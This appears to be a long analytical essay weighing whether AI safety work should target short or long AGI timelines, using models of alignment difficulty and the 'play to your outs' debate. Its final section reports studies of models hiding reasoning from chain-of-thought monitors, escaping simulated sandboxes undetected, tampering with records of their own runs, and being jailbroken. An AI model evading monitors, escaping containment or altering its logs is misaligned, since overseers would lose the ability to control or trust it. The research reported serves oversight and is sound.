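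But Krueger could still be right if tractability varies 100-fold. If the short world were near the bottom of the range and the later world near the top, the gain in tractability would easily outweigh a 20-fold neglect penalty. Kwa also excludes problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation. One reader linked this to a remark by Rob Bensinger that MIRI saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the alignment problem. Another observed that very neglected problems are often neglected because they are hard to work on. This reader had looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organizations to fund.

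The commenter who replied to Krueger allowed that the objection might hold if someone knew almost exactly how many orders of magnitude of effort alignment needs, or if the default chance of success were far below 1%. They asked anyone who disagreed to write down a distribution of difficulty that would make longer timelines the better target.

### How pessimistic does an objector have to be?

A natural distribution to try is the *log-normal*, in which the logarithm of difficulty follows a bell curve. It has no hard minimum, but very low difficulties are very unlikely, so it allows for worlds that are nearly doomed.

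Let μ be the mean of ln D and σ its standard deviation. If σ is 2.3, one standard deviation is a factor of ten in difficulty. For a short world with z units of total work, let u = (ln z − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between that total and the median difficulty. The chance of success is Φ(u), the share of the bell curve to the left of u. An extra unit of work adds φ(u)/(σz) to that chance, where φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u.

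Now give the later world k times as much work. Its score is higher by ln(k)/σ, but an extra unit is only 1/k as large a share of the total. So the unit achieves more in the later world only if the bell curve is more than k times as high there:

**φ(u + ln(k)/σ) > k · φ(u)**

Since φ(u) is proportional to e^(−u²/2), taking logarithms gives u² − (u + ln(k)/σ)² > 2 ln k, which simplifies to

**u < −σ − ln(k)/(2σ)**

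This condition is hard to meet. If σ is large, difficulty is so uncertain that the bell curve rises slowly, and the gain from being nearer the middle rarely makes up for the extra people. If σ is very small, k times as much work is likely to take the later world well past the difficulty, leaving little to fix. The condition is easiest to meet at σ = √(ln(k)/2), where it becomes u < −√(2 ln k). The table gives the highest chance of success the short world can have if extra work is to achieve more in the later one.

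| Work in the later world, relative to the short one | Limit with the spread that most favours the objection | Limit if one standard deviation is a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.9% | 0.55% |
| 10 times | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 20 times | 0.7% | 0.16% |

With the commenter's 20-fold difference in effort, the short world's chance of success has to be below 0.7% whatever the spread, so "far below 1%" was about right.

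Objectors can also test their own forecasts without thinking about σ, because the chances of success in the two worlds determine σ. The next table assumes that the later world gets ten times as much work as the earlier one.

| Chance of success in the short world | Chance in the later world | Effect of a unit of work in the later world, relative to the short one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.23 |
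| 5% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 12 |

Someone who gives the short world a 10% chance and the later world a 50% chance would probably call the short world a lost cause. Yet on this model, work still does more than four times as much good in the short world as in the later one. The objection holds only if the short world is close to hopeless and the later world is not. Pessimism about both isn't enough, as the fourth row shows.

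These results assume that the two worlds are equally probable, that success is equally valuable, alignment equally hard and a unit of work equally useful in both, and that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. The assumption about probability is easy to relax. With ten times the work in the later world, the 1.6% limit rises to about 6% if the later world is three times as probable, as in the older estimates of 20% and 60%. It falls to 0.7% if the later world is half as probable, as with 60% and 30%. The assumption of equal difficulty is harder to judge, because AI that arrives later may be of a different kind, which could make alignment easier or harder.

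The assumption about later effort matters far more than the others. If, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher at the deadline, the extra people in the later world no longer dilute the contribution. Extra work then achieves more in the later world whenever u < −ln(k)/(2σ). With k = 10 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the limit rises from 0.25% to 31%. So uncertainty about difficulty is a strong reply to the objection when the work solves problems directly, but a weak one when it mainly brings in more work.

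### If effort multiplies the odds

A log-normal distribution guarantees that returns increase at the very bottom. Another reasonable model doesn't. Suppose that the log odds of success rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the odds by 10^b. This gives the logistic curve a logarithmic horizontal axis, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended. An extra unit of work adds

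**P(1 − P) · b / z**

When P is close to 0, it almost equals the odds and grows in proportion to z^b, so the marginal effect is proportional to z^(b−1). This effect increases with total effort only if b is greater than 1, meaning that ten times the effort raises the odds more than tenfold.

If b is exactly 1, tenfold effort raises a world's chance of success from 1% to about 9%. Extra work then always achieves more in the world with less work, however low that world's chance is, so the objection never applies. If b is 2, tenfold effort raises the chance from 1% to 50%, and the objection holds for k = 10, but only if the short world's chance is below 2.2%. No value of b raises this limit above about 2.6%, which is fairly close to the log-normal limit of 1.6%.

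These limits are much lower than the 15% that applies when a year of work moves the log odds equally in both worlds (with probabilities of 60% and 30%). Most of the difference comes from the number of other people working on the problem. When more people work on it, a year of work is a smaller share of the total and moves the log odds less.

### How hard do people think alignment is?

Most published views on the difficulty of alignment aren't expressed in units that fit these formulas. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turns this scale into ten levels, based on which techniques would be sufficient. At level 2, training on human feedback is enough. Level 6 requires advanced tools for seeing what happens inside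 a model, and level 9 requires abandoning deep learning. The levels are only a ranking, and Martin suspects big jumps after levels 5 and 7, so they give no value for σ. They do show that people think alignment could take very different amounts of work.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives substantial probability to alignment being about as hard as the Apollo program, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks current models are mostly well aligned. But researchers can still check what these models do, and Hubinger argues that the hard parts begin when they no longer can. If so, recent successes are only weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

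Dearnaley converts Olah's scale into person-years, mostly by asking AI models for rough estimates. Steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has so far taken between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle estimate of 10,000. Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, unless it turns out to require a new paradigm.

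Suppose someone gives an 80% probability to the range between those two projects. One standard deviation is then a factor of about seven, and the median difficulty is about 270,000 person-years. If the short world added nothing to the 10,000 person-years already done, it would have about a 5% chance of success. For the objection to hold when the short world is compared with a later world that has ten times the work, that chance would have to be below 0.5%. Extra work is instead nearly three times as effective in the short world. Even with the lowest estimate of past work, 3,600 person-years, the short world has a 1.5% chance, which is still above the 0.5% threshold. The 80% is an assumption, but not an optimistic one, since it makes the median difficulty 27 times the work done so far.

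A narrower range can reverse the result. Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the detailed work. At the field's recent growth of about 20% a year, people will have done about two and a half times as much in total after five years. Taken at face value, "10% done" would doom every world in which AI arrives within about twelve years. With 10,000 person-years done, it implies a difficulty of 100,000. Compare a short world that stops at 10,000 with a later one that reaches 100,000:

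| Uncertainty around 100,000 (one standard deviation) | Chance of success in the short world | Where extra work achieves more |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 0.04% | Later world, by 25 times |
| A factor of 3 | 1.8% | About equal |
| A factor of 10 | 16% | Short world, by 6 times |

The best guess is the same in every row. To prefer the later world, an objector must be about two-thirds confident that the answer lies within a factor of three of 100,000. Nobody has published evidence that would justify that much confidence, and estimates of the work already done vary by more than a factor of seven.

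How much more work the later world will get is easier to estimate, though still uncertain. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the whole field, including non-technical work, grew from 400 to 1,100. Between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, total work would increase about 6-fold if it grew at the technical researchers' rate, about 15-fold at the whole field's rate, and about 4-fold at 20% a year. The most favourable limits for the objection are then between about 1% and 4%. Karnofsky's floor of 10% and Greenblatt's 25% for a world with almost no political will are well above this range, although neither figure is specifically about 2027. Yudkowsky's estimate is below this range.

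AI labour could make the two worlds more alike. Dearnaley suggests that a data centre of sufficiently trustworthy AI researchers might contribute millions of person-years within a few years, with people supervising and checking their results. Hubinger also favours using AI for as much alignment research as possible, but warns that there may not be enough time at the end if developers are in a race. If most of the useful work in any world happens in that final period, decades of earlier human work make less difference, and k could be as low as 2. The short world would then be less neglected by comparison, and the most favourable limit for the objection would rise to 12%.

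### Success that owes nothing to work

An objector can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. The limits apply to the chance that *work* succeeds, which excludes the chance that alignment is easy anyway. Suppose someone gives the short world a 10% chance of success, but 9.5 percentage points of that come from the possibility that alignment is trivial. In the remaining cases, the chance of success is about 0.55%. If the later world gets ten times as much work, the objection then holds when one standard deviation of difficulty is between a factor of about two and a factor of seven.

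The possibility that alignment is impossible has no such effect on the comparison. If there is a 40% chance of that, work loses 40% of its value in both worlds. It does lower the overall forecast, so the test should use the chance of success given that alignment is possible and not trivial. The comparison is harder to make if alignment needs a paradigm nobody has found yet. Olah's scale places P versus NP beyond Apollo, but Dearnaley very roughly guesses that it will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, similar to steam-engine safety. P versus NP is hard because few people are able to work on it and nobody knows which idea will succeed. If alignment is like that, much of the work done so far may not count. The short world could have less than the minimum work needed, or the few people pursuing the right idea could be extremely valuable, and a total in person-years doesn't show which is true.

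Finishing the research may not be enough either. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies to Hubinger that developers could still fail at an easy problem. They might rush to superintelligence for fear of a competitor before doing the work, or rely on methods that succeeded with a weaker model and get no chance to fix them when they fail on a stronger one. One reader objected that a problem you have to get right the first time isn't easy, and that Olah's scale should already include this. Whether or not it counts as part of the difficulty, this possibility gives the objector an argument that uncertainty about difficulty doesn't answer. If returns are logarithmic, the two worlds are equally probable, and the later world has ten times as much work, then the later world is the better target when developers in the short world are less than a tenth as likely as those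 in the later world to use a solution once they have it.

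## Should one plan for the worlds in which success is still possible?

Someone who thinks the near future is almost hopeless still has to choose what to work on. A popular answer in AI safety is to "play to your outs". An *out* is a possible development, perhaps an unlikely one, that would still allow success from a losing position, and the advice is to find one and prepare for it. This works well in card games, but it needs much more care when some people use it as a reason to work on longer timelines.

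### A card player's advice

The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering. In April 2022, Eli Rose brought it up while discussing Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay with Jeffrey Ladish and Seraphina Nix, and Ladish made it the subject of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A good Magic player who is losing works out which cards could still win the game, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, and plans for one of those things to happen. Limiting the damage and taking small gains is tempting, but it almost always fails when the player is far enough behind.

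Suppose a player has one card left to draw and will lose next turn unless they draw one of the three winning cards among the 30 in the deck (the numbers are invented). A winning card helps only if the player has saved enough resources to use it. Spending the resources on defence now would make the defeat less lopsided, while saving them gives a 10% chance of winning. The player can plan as if a winning card will come, because they lose with any of the other 27 whatever they do.

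A card player can safely ignore any draw after which every available play gives the same result. This includes both hopeless draws and draws so good that any play would win. The choice of play matters only for the remaining draws, so the player is reasoning about marginal effects.

In practice, Yudkowsky's advice to maximize dignity, measured in log odds, meant continuing with sensible work and being ready for a "miracle", his word for any surprise that makes the problem easier than he expected. In an earlier discussion, he gave the example of a trusted team that could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them. He had a few ideas for such a team to try, though he called them "stupid". He also thought that if a miracle happened, exploiting it would plausibly require the same kind of team.

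Ladish considered this strategy identical to playing to your outs and objected only to the framing. A web search for "dying with dignity" mostly returned results about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, and he found that association demotivating. He also mentioned that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had demotivated a leading alignment researcher. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, but not that his own framing would be better for people in general. One reader preferred Yudkowsky's version because people who have already accepted that they will probably die may be less likely to panic when a miracle does appear. This disagreement is about psychology, and neither side had evidence beyond personal experience.

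Whether the strategies are identical depends on how people use log odds. If they apply them to humanity's overall chance of survival, anything that raises the log odds also raises the chance, and Ladish is right. If they score each scenario separately and average the scores, the two strategies can favor different projects. Suppose there is a 90% chance that things are as bad as they look, with a 0.01% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that the pessimists have missed something and the chance of survival is 40%. One project would double the odds of survival only in the bad case, and another only in the better case. By average log odds, the first project is worth nine times as much. But it adds only 0.009 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds 1.7, so the card player would choose the second.

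### Looking for outs in a short timeline

Ladish suggested looking for things like new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers, and policies that would gain time or calm the race between developers, none of which requires setting short timelines aside.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, looks for ways to succeed on a very short timeline. He thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that a pause, or at least a drastic slowdown, will be necessary within six to twelve months in many of the worlds where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time. He recommends lobbying the AI companies and California's government for a pause or slowdown now, and turning to Congress and the White House if a much more severe AI incident happens within six months. Such an incident resembles a card player's out, because the people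 preparing for it don't control whether it comes but need to be ready if it does.

Another possible out is that alignment proves easy, but this is useful for planning only if work still affects the result. For example, existing methods might be enough if companies take the trouble to apply them, and work can affect whether they do. Planners therefore have to multiply the chance that an out appears by how much preparation would help if it does.

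### Treating a later date as the out

Delaney uses the phrase differently, for the argument that pessimists should work on longer timelines because the worlds that survive probably have them. In this usage, the "out" is the date AI arrives.

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It describes a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no approach can reduce that risk in the near term. Such a researcher should choose bigger, slower projects, even if the catastrophe will probably come before they are finished, because the faster projects are useless by assumption. Building a research community, recruiting people and doing foundational work would therefore remain valuable however pessimistic the researcher is.

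This argument is valid. If near-term work achieves exactly nothing, a long-term project with any chance of mattering is better, however soon AI is likely to arrive. But if near-term work has any positive effect, the choice depends on timelines. If AI has a 95% chance of arriving soon and a 5% chance of arriving later, near-term work is better if its marginal effect exceeds one-nineteenth of the long-term project's. So to justify the long-term project, the researcher needs to be sure that near-term work is almost worthless, which takes much more than failing to think of a promising approach.

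The post's author doesn't hold the view that no near-term approach can help, and recommends funding a mixture of projects because some might work in time. A reader went further and doubted that anyone could justify that view, since in the reader's opinion people had barely tried any near-term approaches. A participant in another discussion raised a third option, suggesting that if the extreme pessimists are right, perhaps people should leave AI safety and do something else worthwhile. The argument for slow projects shows only that they are better than useless fast ones. If slow projects have a 5% chance of having enough time, work on malaria could easily be a better choice.

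### Reasoning backwards from survival

Delaney's argument starts from the worlds that survive and asks what they have in common. Take a short-timeline world with a 10% chance of survival and a long-timeline world with a 60% chance, and suppose that they are equally likely. Then:

**P(long, given survival) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%**

**P(short, given doom) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%**

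AI probably arrived late, then, if humanity survives, and early if it doesn't. Someone could cite the 86% as a reason to work on long timelines, or the 69% as a reason to work on short ones. Both figures are correct, but neither depends on how much the work would change the chance of survival. If a project would add 2 percentage points to that chance in the short world or 1 point in the long world, aiming it at the short world adds 1 point overall and aiming it at the long world adds half a point. If the effects are reversed, aiming at the long world is better by the same margin, even though the 86% and the 69% stay the same.

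Planning around the worlds in which we survive can mislead most when one of those worlds is very safe. If the chance of survival in the long-timelines world were 99%, that world would account for 91% of the total chance of survival, but there would be almost nothing left to fix in it. Similarly, a card player would ignore a draw that wins however they play it.

Each percentage correctly measures the value of work under one assumption. The 86% is correct if work raises the chance of success by the same proportion in every world, which could be true of work on one step of a plan whose other steps must also succeed. The 69% is correct if work removes the same proportion of the risk in every world, as a safeguard might if it stopped one in twenty of the takeovers that would otherwise succeed. The next table applies both assumptions, and the logistic curve, to the same two worlds.

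| What a project does in either world | Gain in the short world (10%) | Gain in the long world (60%) | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of success by a twentieth | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | Long, by 6 times |
| Removes a twentieth of the risk | 4.5 points | 2.0 points | Short, by 2.25 times |
| Raises the odds of success by a twentieth | 0.45 points | 1.2 points | Long, by 2.6 times |

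The bottom row lies between the other two because the slope of the logistic curve is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. Someone who reasons only from survival or only from doom uses just one of those two factors. For a very small project, the bottom row's ratio is 6 divided by 2.25, or about 2.7.

The table also assumes that a project has the same proportional effect in both worlds, which favors the long one. If ten times as many people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives in the long world, and returns are logarithmic, one project's share of the total falls to a tenth. The 3-point gain in the top row then becomes 0.3 points, and the gain is larger in the short world in every row. Delaney's argument is therefore strongest for work that spreads, such as recruiting people who recruit others, because a larger field doesn't dilute it in the same way.

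### The firefighting argument

Delaney calls the opposite argument "firefighting": if P(doom) is fairly low, one should focus on short timelines because much of the danger comes from them. For example, the median catastrophe might happen at the 20th percentile of arrival dates.

Suppose short timelines have a 20% probability and a 20% risk of catastrophe, while longer ones have an 80% probability and a 5% risk. The overall risk is 8%, and half of it comes from the shortest fifth of timelines, much as in Delaney's example. If a project would remove a tenth of the risk in either world, it cuts the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points whichever world it targets. If short timelines leave so little time that the same project would remove only a twentieth of the risk there, targeting them cuts the overall risk by 0.2 points. Targeting longer timelines is then twice as effective, even though short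 timelines still account for half the overall risk.

Firefighting is better than counting survivors in one respect, because it directs people to where something needs fixing. But fire crews also have to consider which buildings they can still save.

### Where the card game stops being a good model

Several readers of Ladish's essay thought the comparison to Magic failed because a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody has a list of the developments that would save humanity from misaligned AI. One warned against ever assuming that a supposed out really is one, or that the known outs are a large share of all outs. Another pointed out that in complicated games, one of your outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than you expect, in which case ordinary good play is better than staking everything on a particular card.

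Pursuing a known out can make unknown ones less likely to succeed. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival, with 2 percentage points coming from an out that everyone has identified and 3 from outs nobody has thought of yet. A drastic plan raises the first figure to 3 but makes enough enemies to halve the second. The overall chance of survival falls to 4.5%, even though the known out has become 50% more likely to succeed.

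Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but didn't see how Yudkowsky's approach avoided the difficulty, since people without a route to victory will probably lose. He didn't know of any outs himself, but was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would come up with one. This is a reasonable answer, but it removes most of the card-game analogy's appeal, because a player who doesn't know any outs and builds up generally useful resources is doing much what Yudkowsky recommended.

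Yudkowsky mainly objected to people who condition on what he called a "comfortable improbability". When they meet a strong argument that their clever scheme can't work, they reply that in that case everyone is dead anyway, and carry on as if the argument were wrong. They then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. If each of these assumptions has an independent 30% chance of being true, the person is planning for 30% of possible futures after the first, 9% after the second and 0.24% after the fifth. Yudkowsky thought that if betting everything on an improbable assumption were ever justified, a person could do it only once, but in his experience people who reason this way don't count how many times they have done it.

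Assuming a later arrival date can easily lead to other such assumptions. Someone who plans for 2045 because 2027 looks hopeless may also assume that governments will have become cooperative by then and that today's research will still apply to the AI of that time. In a 2022 exchange about Yudkowsky's pessimism, one reader set out a detailed plan for controlling AI through the supply of computer chips, and said that all of it depended on having until at least 2035. The reader soon added that another week of evidence had made timelines of five to fifteen years seem most plausible, and that it was time to raise the alarm. They still supported the plan's measures but wanted them much faster.

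Ladish conceded that his framing could encourage comfortable improbabilities. He proposed distinguishing these from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction, which he thought people could legitimately assume. Some readers didn't find this very reassuring, because a person attached to a scheme will probably consider it essential. Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A critic replied that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to find than one that solves the problem, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one. Ladish responded that people inclined to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That example is only partly reassuring, because the attack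 still killed more than a dozen people.

Another difference is that in a game, any win is better than any loss. A drastic measure that makes extinction 2 percentage points less likely may be worth a great deal of suffering, as one reader observed, but it might not be worth it for a reduction of 0.02 points. Someone following "play to your outs" would take the measure in both cases if nothing better were available.

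### When everyone plays a different out

A card player also doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. One of Ladish's readers imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to interfere with each other much of the time.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a current example. One group of plans aims for a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. The fallback is for companies that take alignment seriously to use whatever lead they have for last-minute alignment research. Alexander uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to refer to the view that companies and their employees should simply stop, without a plan for what happens if others carry on. He worries that people are proposing to give up the fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or for no increase at all.

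Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of survival, while the fallback would give it 30%. The overall chance of survival is then 35%. If a campaign raises the chance of a pause to 10.5%, but drives enough careful people out of the leading companies to reduce the chance of survival under the fallback to 25%, the overall chance falls to about 31%. If the campaign had not affected the fallback, the overall chance would have risen slightly, to 35.25%.

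Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a better kind of unilateral pause needn't do this damage. A company would stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if competitors failed to follow. The two authors disagree about which kind of pause deserves attention, and so about how much of the fallback a pause would sacrifice. Irving's version is closer to how a careful card player would behave, because it includes a plan for competitors not following.

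So does the AI Futures Project's position, as Lifland (2026) describes it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It would want development to resume only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

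### When an assumption is safe to make

Ladish's distinction can be made more precise. Let E be the event that someone is tempted to assume, such as a government agreement or a late arrival of AI. The full value of a piece of work is:

**P(E) × gain if E happens + P(not E) × gain if E does not happen**

Planning as if E will happen means dropping the second term. That is harmless if E is necessary for success, because humanity then fails without E whatever anyone does, and the second term is zero. It is also harmless if the work in question would make no difference without E. But comparing that work with something else still requires multiplying the first term by P(E). A researcher who believes that alignment research is useless without an international agreement can choose between two research projects as if the agreement were certain, but needs its actual probability to choose between research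 and lobbying for the agreement.

Late arrival usually isn't necessary for success. In the example with survival chances of 10% and 60%, the short world still accounts for 14% of the total chance of survival. Assuming that AI will arrive late leaves out that 14%, along with whatever work in the short world could have added to it. Leaving it out is justified only if work there achieves nothing, which is what the doomed-worlds objection claims. So "play to your outs" is a memorable way to state the objection, but it doesn't independently support it.

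### An out that takes forty years

In August 2026, *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* applied this reasoning to an unusually slow project. Reprogenetics means engineering the genomes of future children, in this case to produce many more people of exceptional intelligence. As adults, they might solve alignment or find some other way to avoid catastrophe. Because they first have to grow up, the FAQ concedes that the project is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

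The FAQ also contains a brief version of the doomed-worlds objection. It argues that very short timelines are "pretty intractable" because, if AGI is five years away, there are few ways out unless alignment is easy, and that people should consider this when setting priorities. The FAQ considers alignment extremely hard, comparing it to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon, so it doesn't treat a quick solution as feasible. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than that has much less reason to give up on worlds where AGI is five years away.

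Unlike an argument that simply assumes survival, the FAQ counts the probability of having enough time. Suppose AGI has a fixed chance, h, of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and that its arrival means catastrophe. If faster progress in reprogenetics would save the world in year 40 instead of year 50, the reduction in risk is the chance that AGI would have arrived in between:

**(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50**

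The top two rows below use the FAQ's values for h, and the others extend the calculation to shorter timelines.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median time to AGI | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 points |
| Probably 30%, but with a one-in-five chance that it is really 3% | 2.6 years | 1.6 points |

For slow projects, a person's median matters much less than how much probability they leave for being wrong about it. Going from 10% to 20% a year makes the project about 80 times less valuable, which seems to count heavily against it now that many forecasters expect AGI within a few years. But the bottom row, which has the shortest median of all, shows a much larger gain than the row above it, and almost all of that gain comes from the one-in-five chance that today's forecasts are badly wrong and AGI is decades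 away.

A slow project can also depend on an out that appears much sooner. *New cause area*, which also argues for amplifying human intelligence, calls a pause or slowdown the main plausible hope if timelines are short, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". According to the FAQ, if there is a single long-term out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. On this view, a successful pause turns a short timeline into a long one, and people preparing for the long one work on the out that the pause still needs.

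These figures are the gain from speeding up the whole field by ten years, assuming the amplified humans then succeed. One person's contribution would be a small part of that. The FAQ argues that the field is so neglected that a newcomer might be the third person working on it, compared with the 3,000th in AI safety, but it doesn't estimate how much time a newcomer would save. It also acknowledges that it leaves out the ways amplifying intelligence could make AI more dangerous. Even if all this goes well, the 1.6-point gain in the bottom row is not especially hard for near-term work to match. An effort of similar size would match it by adding 2 points to the chance of survival in the four cases out of five where AGI is close.

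## Are the shortest-timeline worlds in fact beyond help?

Suppose AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, about thirteen months after December 2026. The objection holds only if extra work in those months would hardly change the outcome. If a later world is equally likely and will get ten times as much work, it is the better target only when work in the short-timeline world has less than about a 1.6% chance of succeeding.

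Nobody can measure the chance that the shortest-timeline worlds can be helped, and most of the research published in 2025 and 2026 shows how dangerous a short timeline would be without showing how much anyone could reduce the danger.

### Less warning, and less time to use it

MacAskill and Taylor expect an early takeoff to be fast, and Forethought's note gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. The software loop is the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will run by itself, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software. Second, if each gain in intelligence takes a lot of money and effort, AI will arrive late and then improve slowly. An early arrival suggests that each gain takes little money and effort.

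Takeoff speed matters because the precautions that MacAskill and Taylor consider most viable use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models help train the stronger ones, monitor them, harden important systems against attack and contribute to alignment research. These precautions work less well if the newest model is far ahead of the last trusted one. A fast takeoff also leaves little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrives.

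In their sketch of 2027, governments and most industries outside software have barely adopted AI, the US government is not investing heavily in safety research, and there is no binding international agreement. The safety community is fairly rich, thanks to its investments in AI companies, but can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

A fast takeoff makes a short timeline more dangerous, but its effect on the value of work depends on when people do it. Work planned for takeoff loses value, because people may have weeks to do it instead of the years they had hoped for. A monitoring system already running when takeoff starts could be worth more, since nobody will have time to build one later.

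### Models that are harder to watch

The best recent evidence for the objection's premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Developers increasingly use one AI to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or both, and tries to block anything harmful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

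凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes an experiment in which models had to solve maths problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take up to 6 minutes. A model that can work out this much without writing anything down may also be able to plan something harmful without leaving a trace in its chain of thought.

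In another, they told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted.

In the most worrying experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed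 the most complicated actions.

Developers have seen the same trend. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but their reasoning remained readable while they did so, and METR found no evidence that they had altered it.

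These results support the objection more strongly than ordinary bad news would, because they show weaknesses in tools that people in a short-timeline world would rely on. But AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In its May 2026 report on how oversight might degrade, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of oversight to erode "without effective intervention". The December results show this erosion, but nobody has yet tested how much a serious intervention would slow it.

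Some AI interpretability researchers have already shifted to near-term work. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to pursue a long-term programme of fully understanding neural networks. It now favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activations and so don't depend on what it writes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Both teams evidently think near-term work is worth doing, but a project that took the full 18 months would finish about five months too late for a 2027 deadline.

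### What a few months of work can change

In the same update, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that were true of all alignment training, a short-timeline world would be in serious trouble, because developers can't train a model on every situation that will arise during a takeoff.

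*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, suggests that some training can improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. But when the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved and results on separate audits did not.

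That last result is an example of what Lindsey complains about, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Training often fails to carry over, and whether it does depends heavily on the training material. *Teaching Claude Why* is unusually useful for the doomed-worlds question because it compares models with and without a piece of work. But the models were older and weaker than today's, and a low score on a test of fictional dilemmas does not imply a low chance of takeover.

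Safeguards against misuse provide a second before-and-after comparison. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still broke every system they tested. The result shows that companies can greatly improve a defence within one product cycle, but it concerns people misusing AI, which is a different problem from an AI pursuing its own ends.

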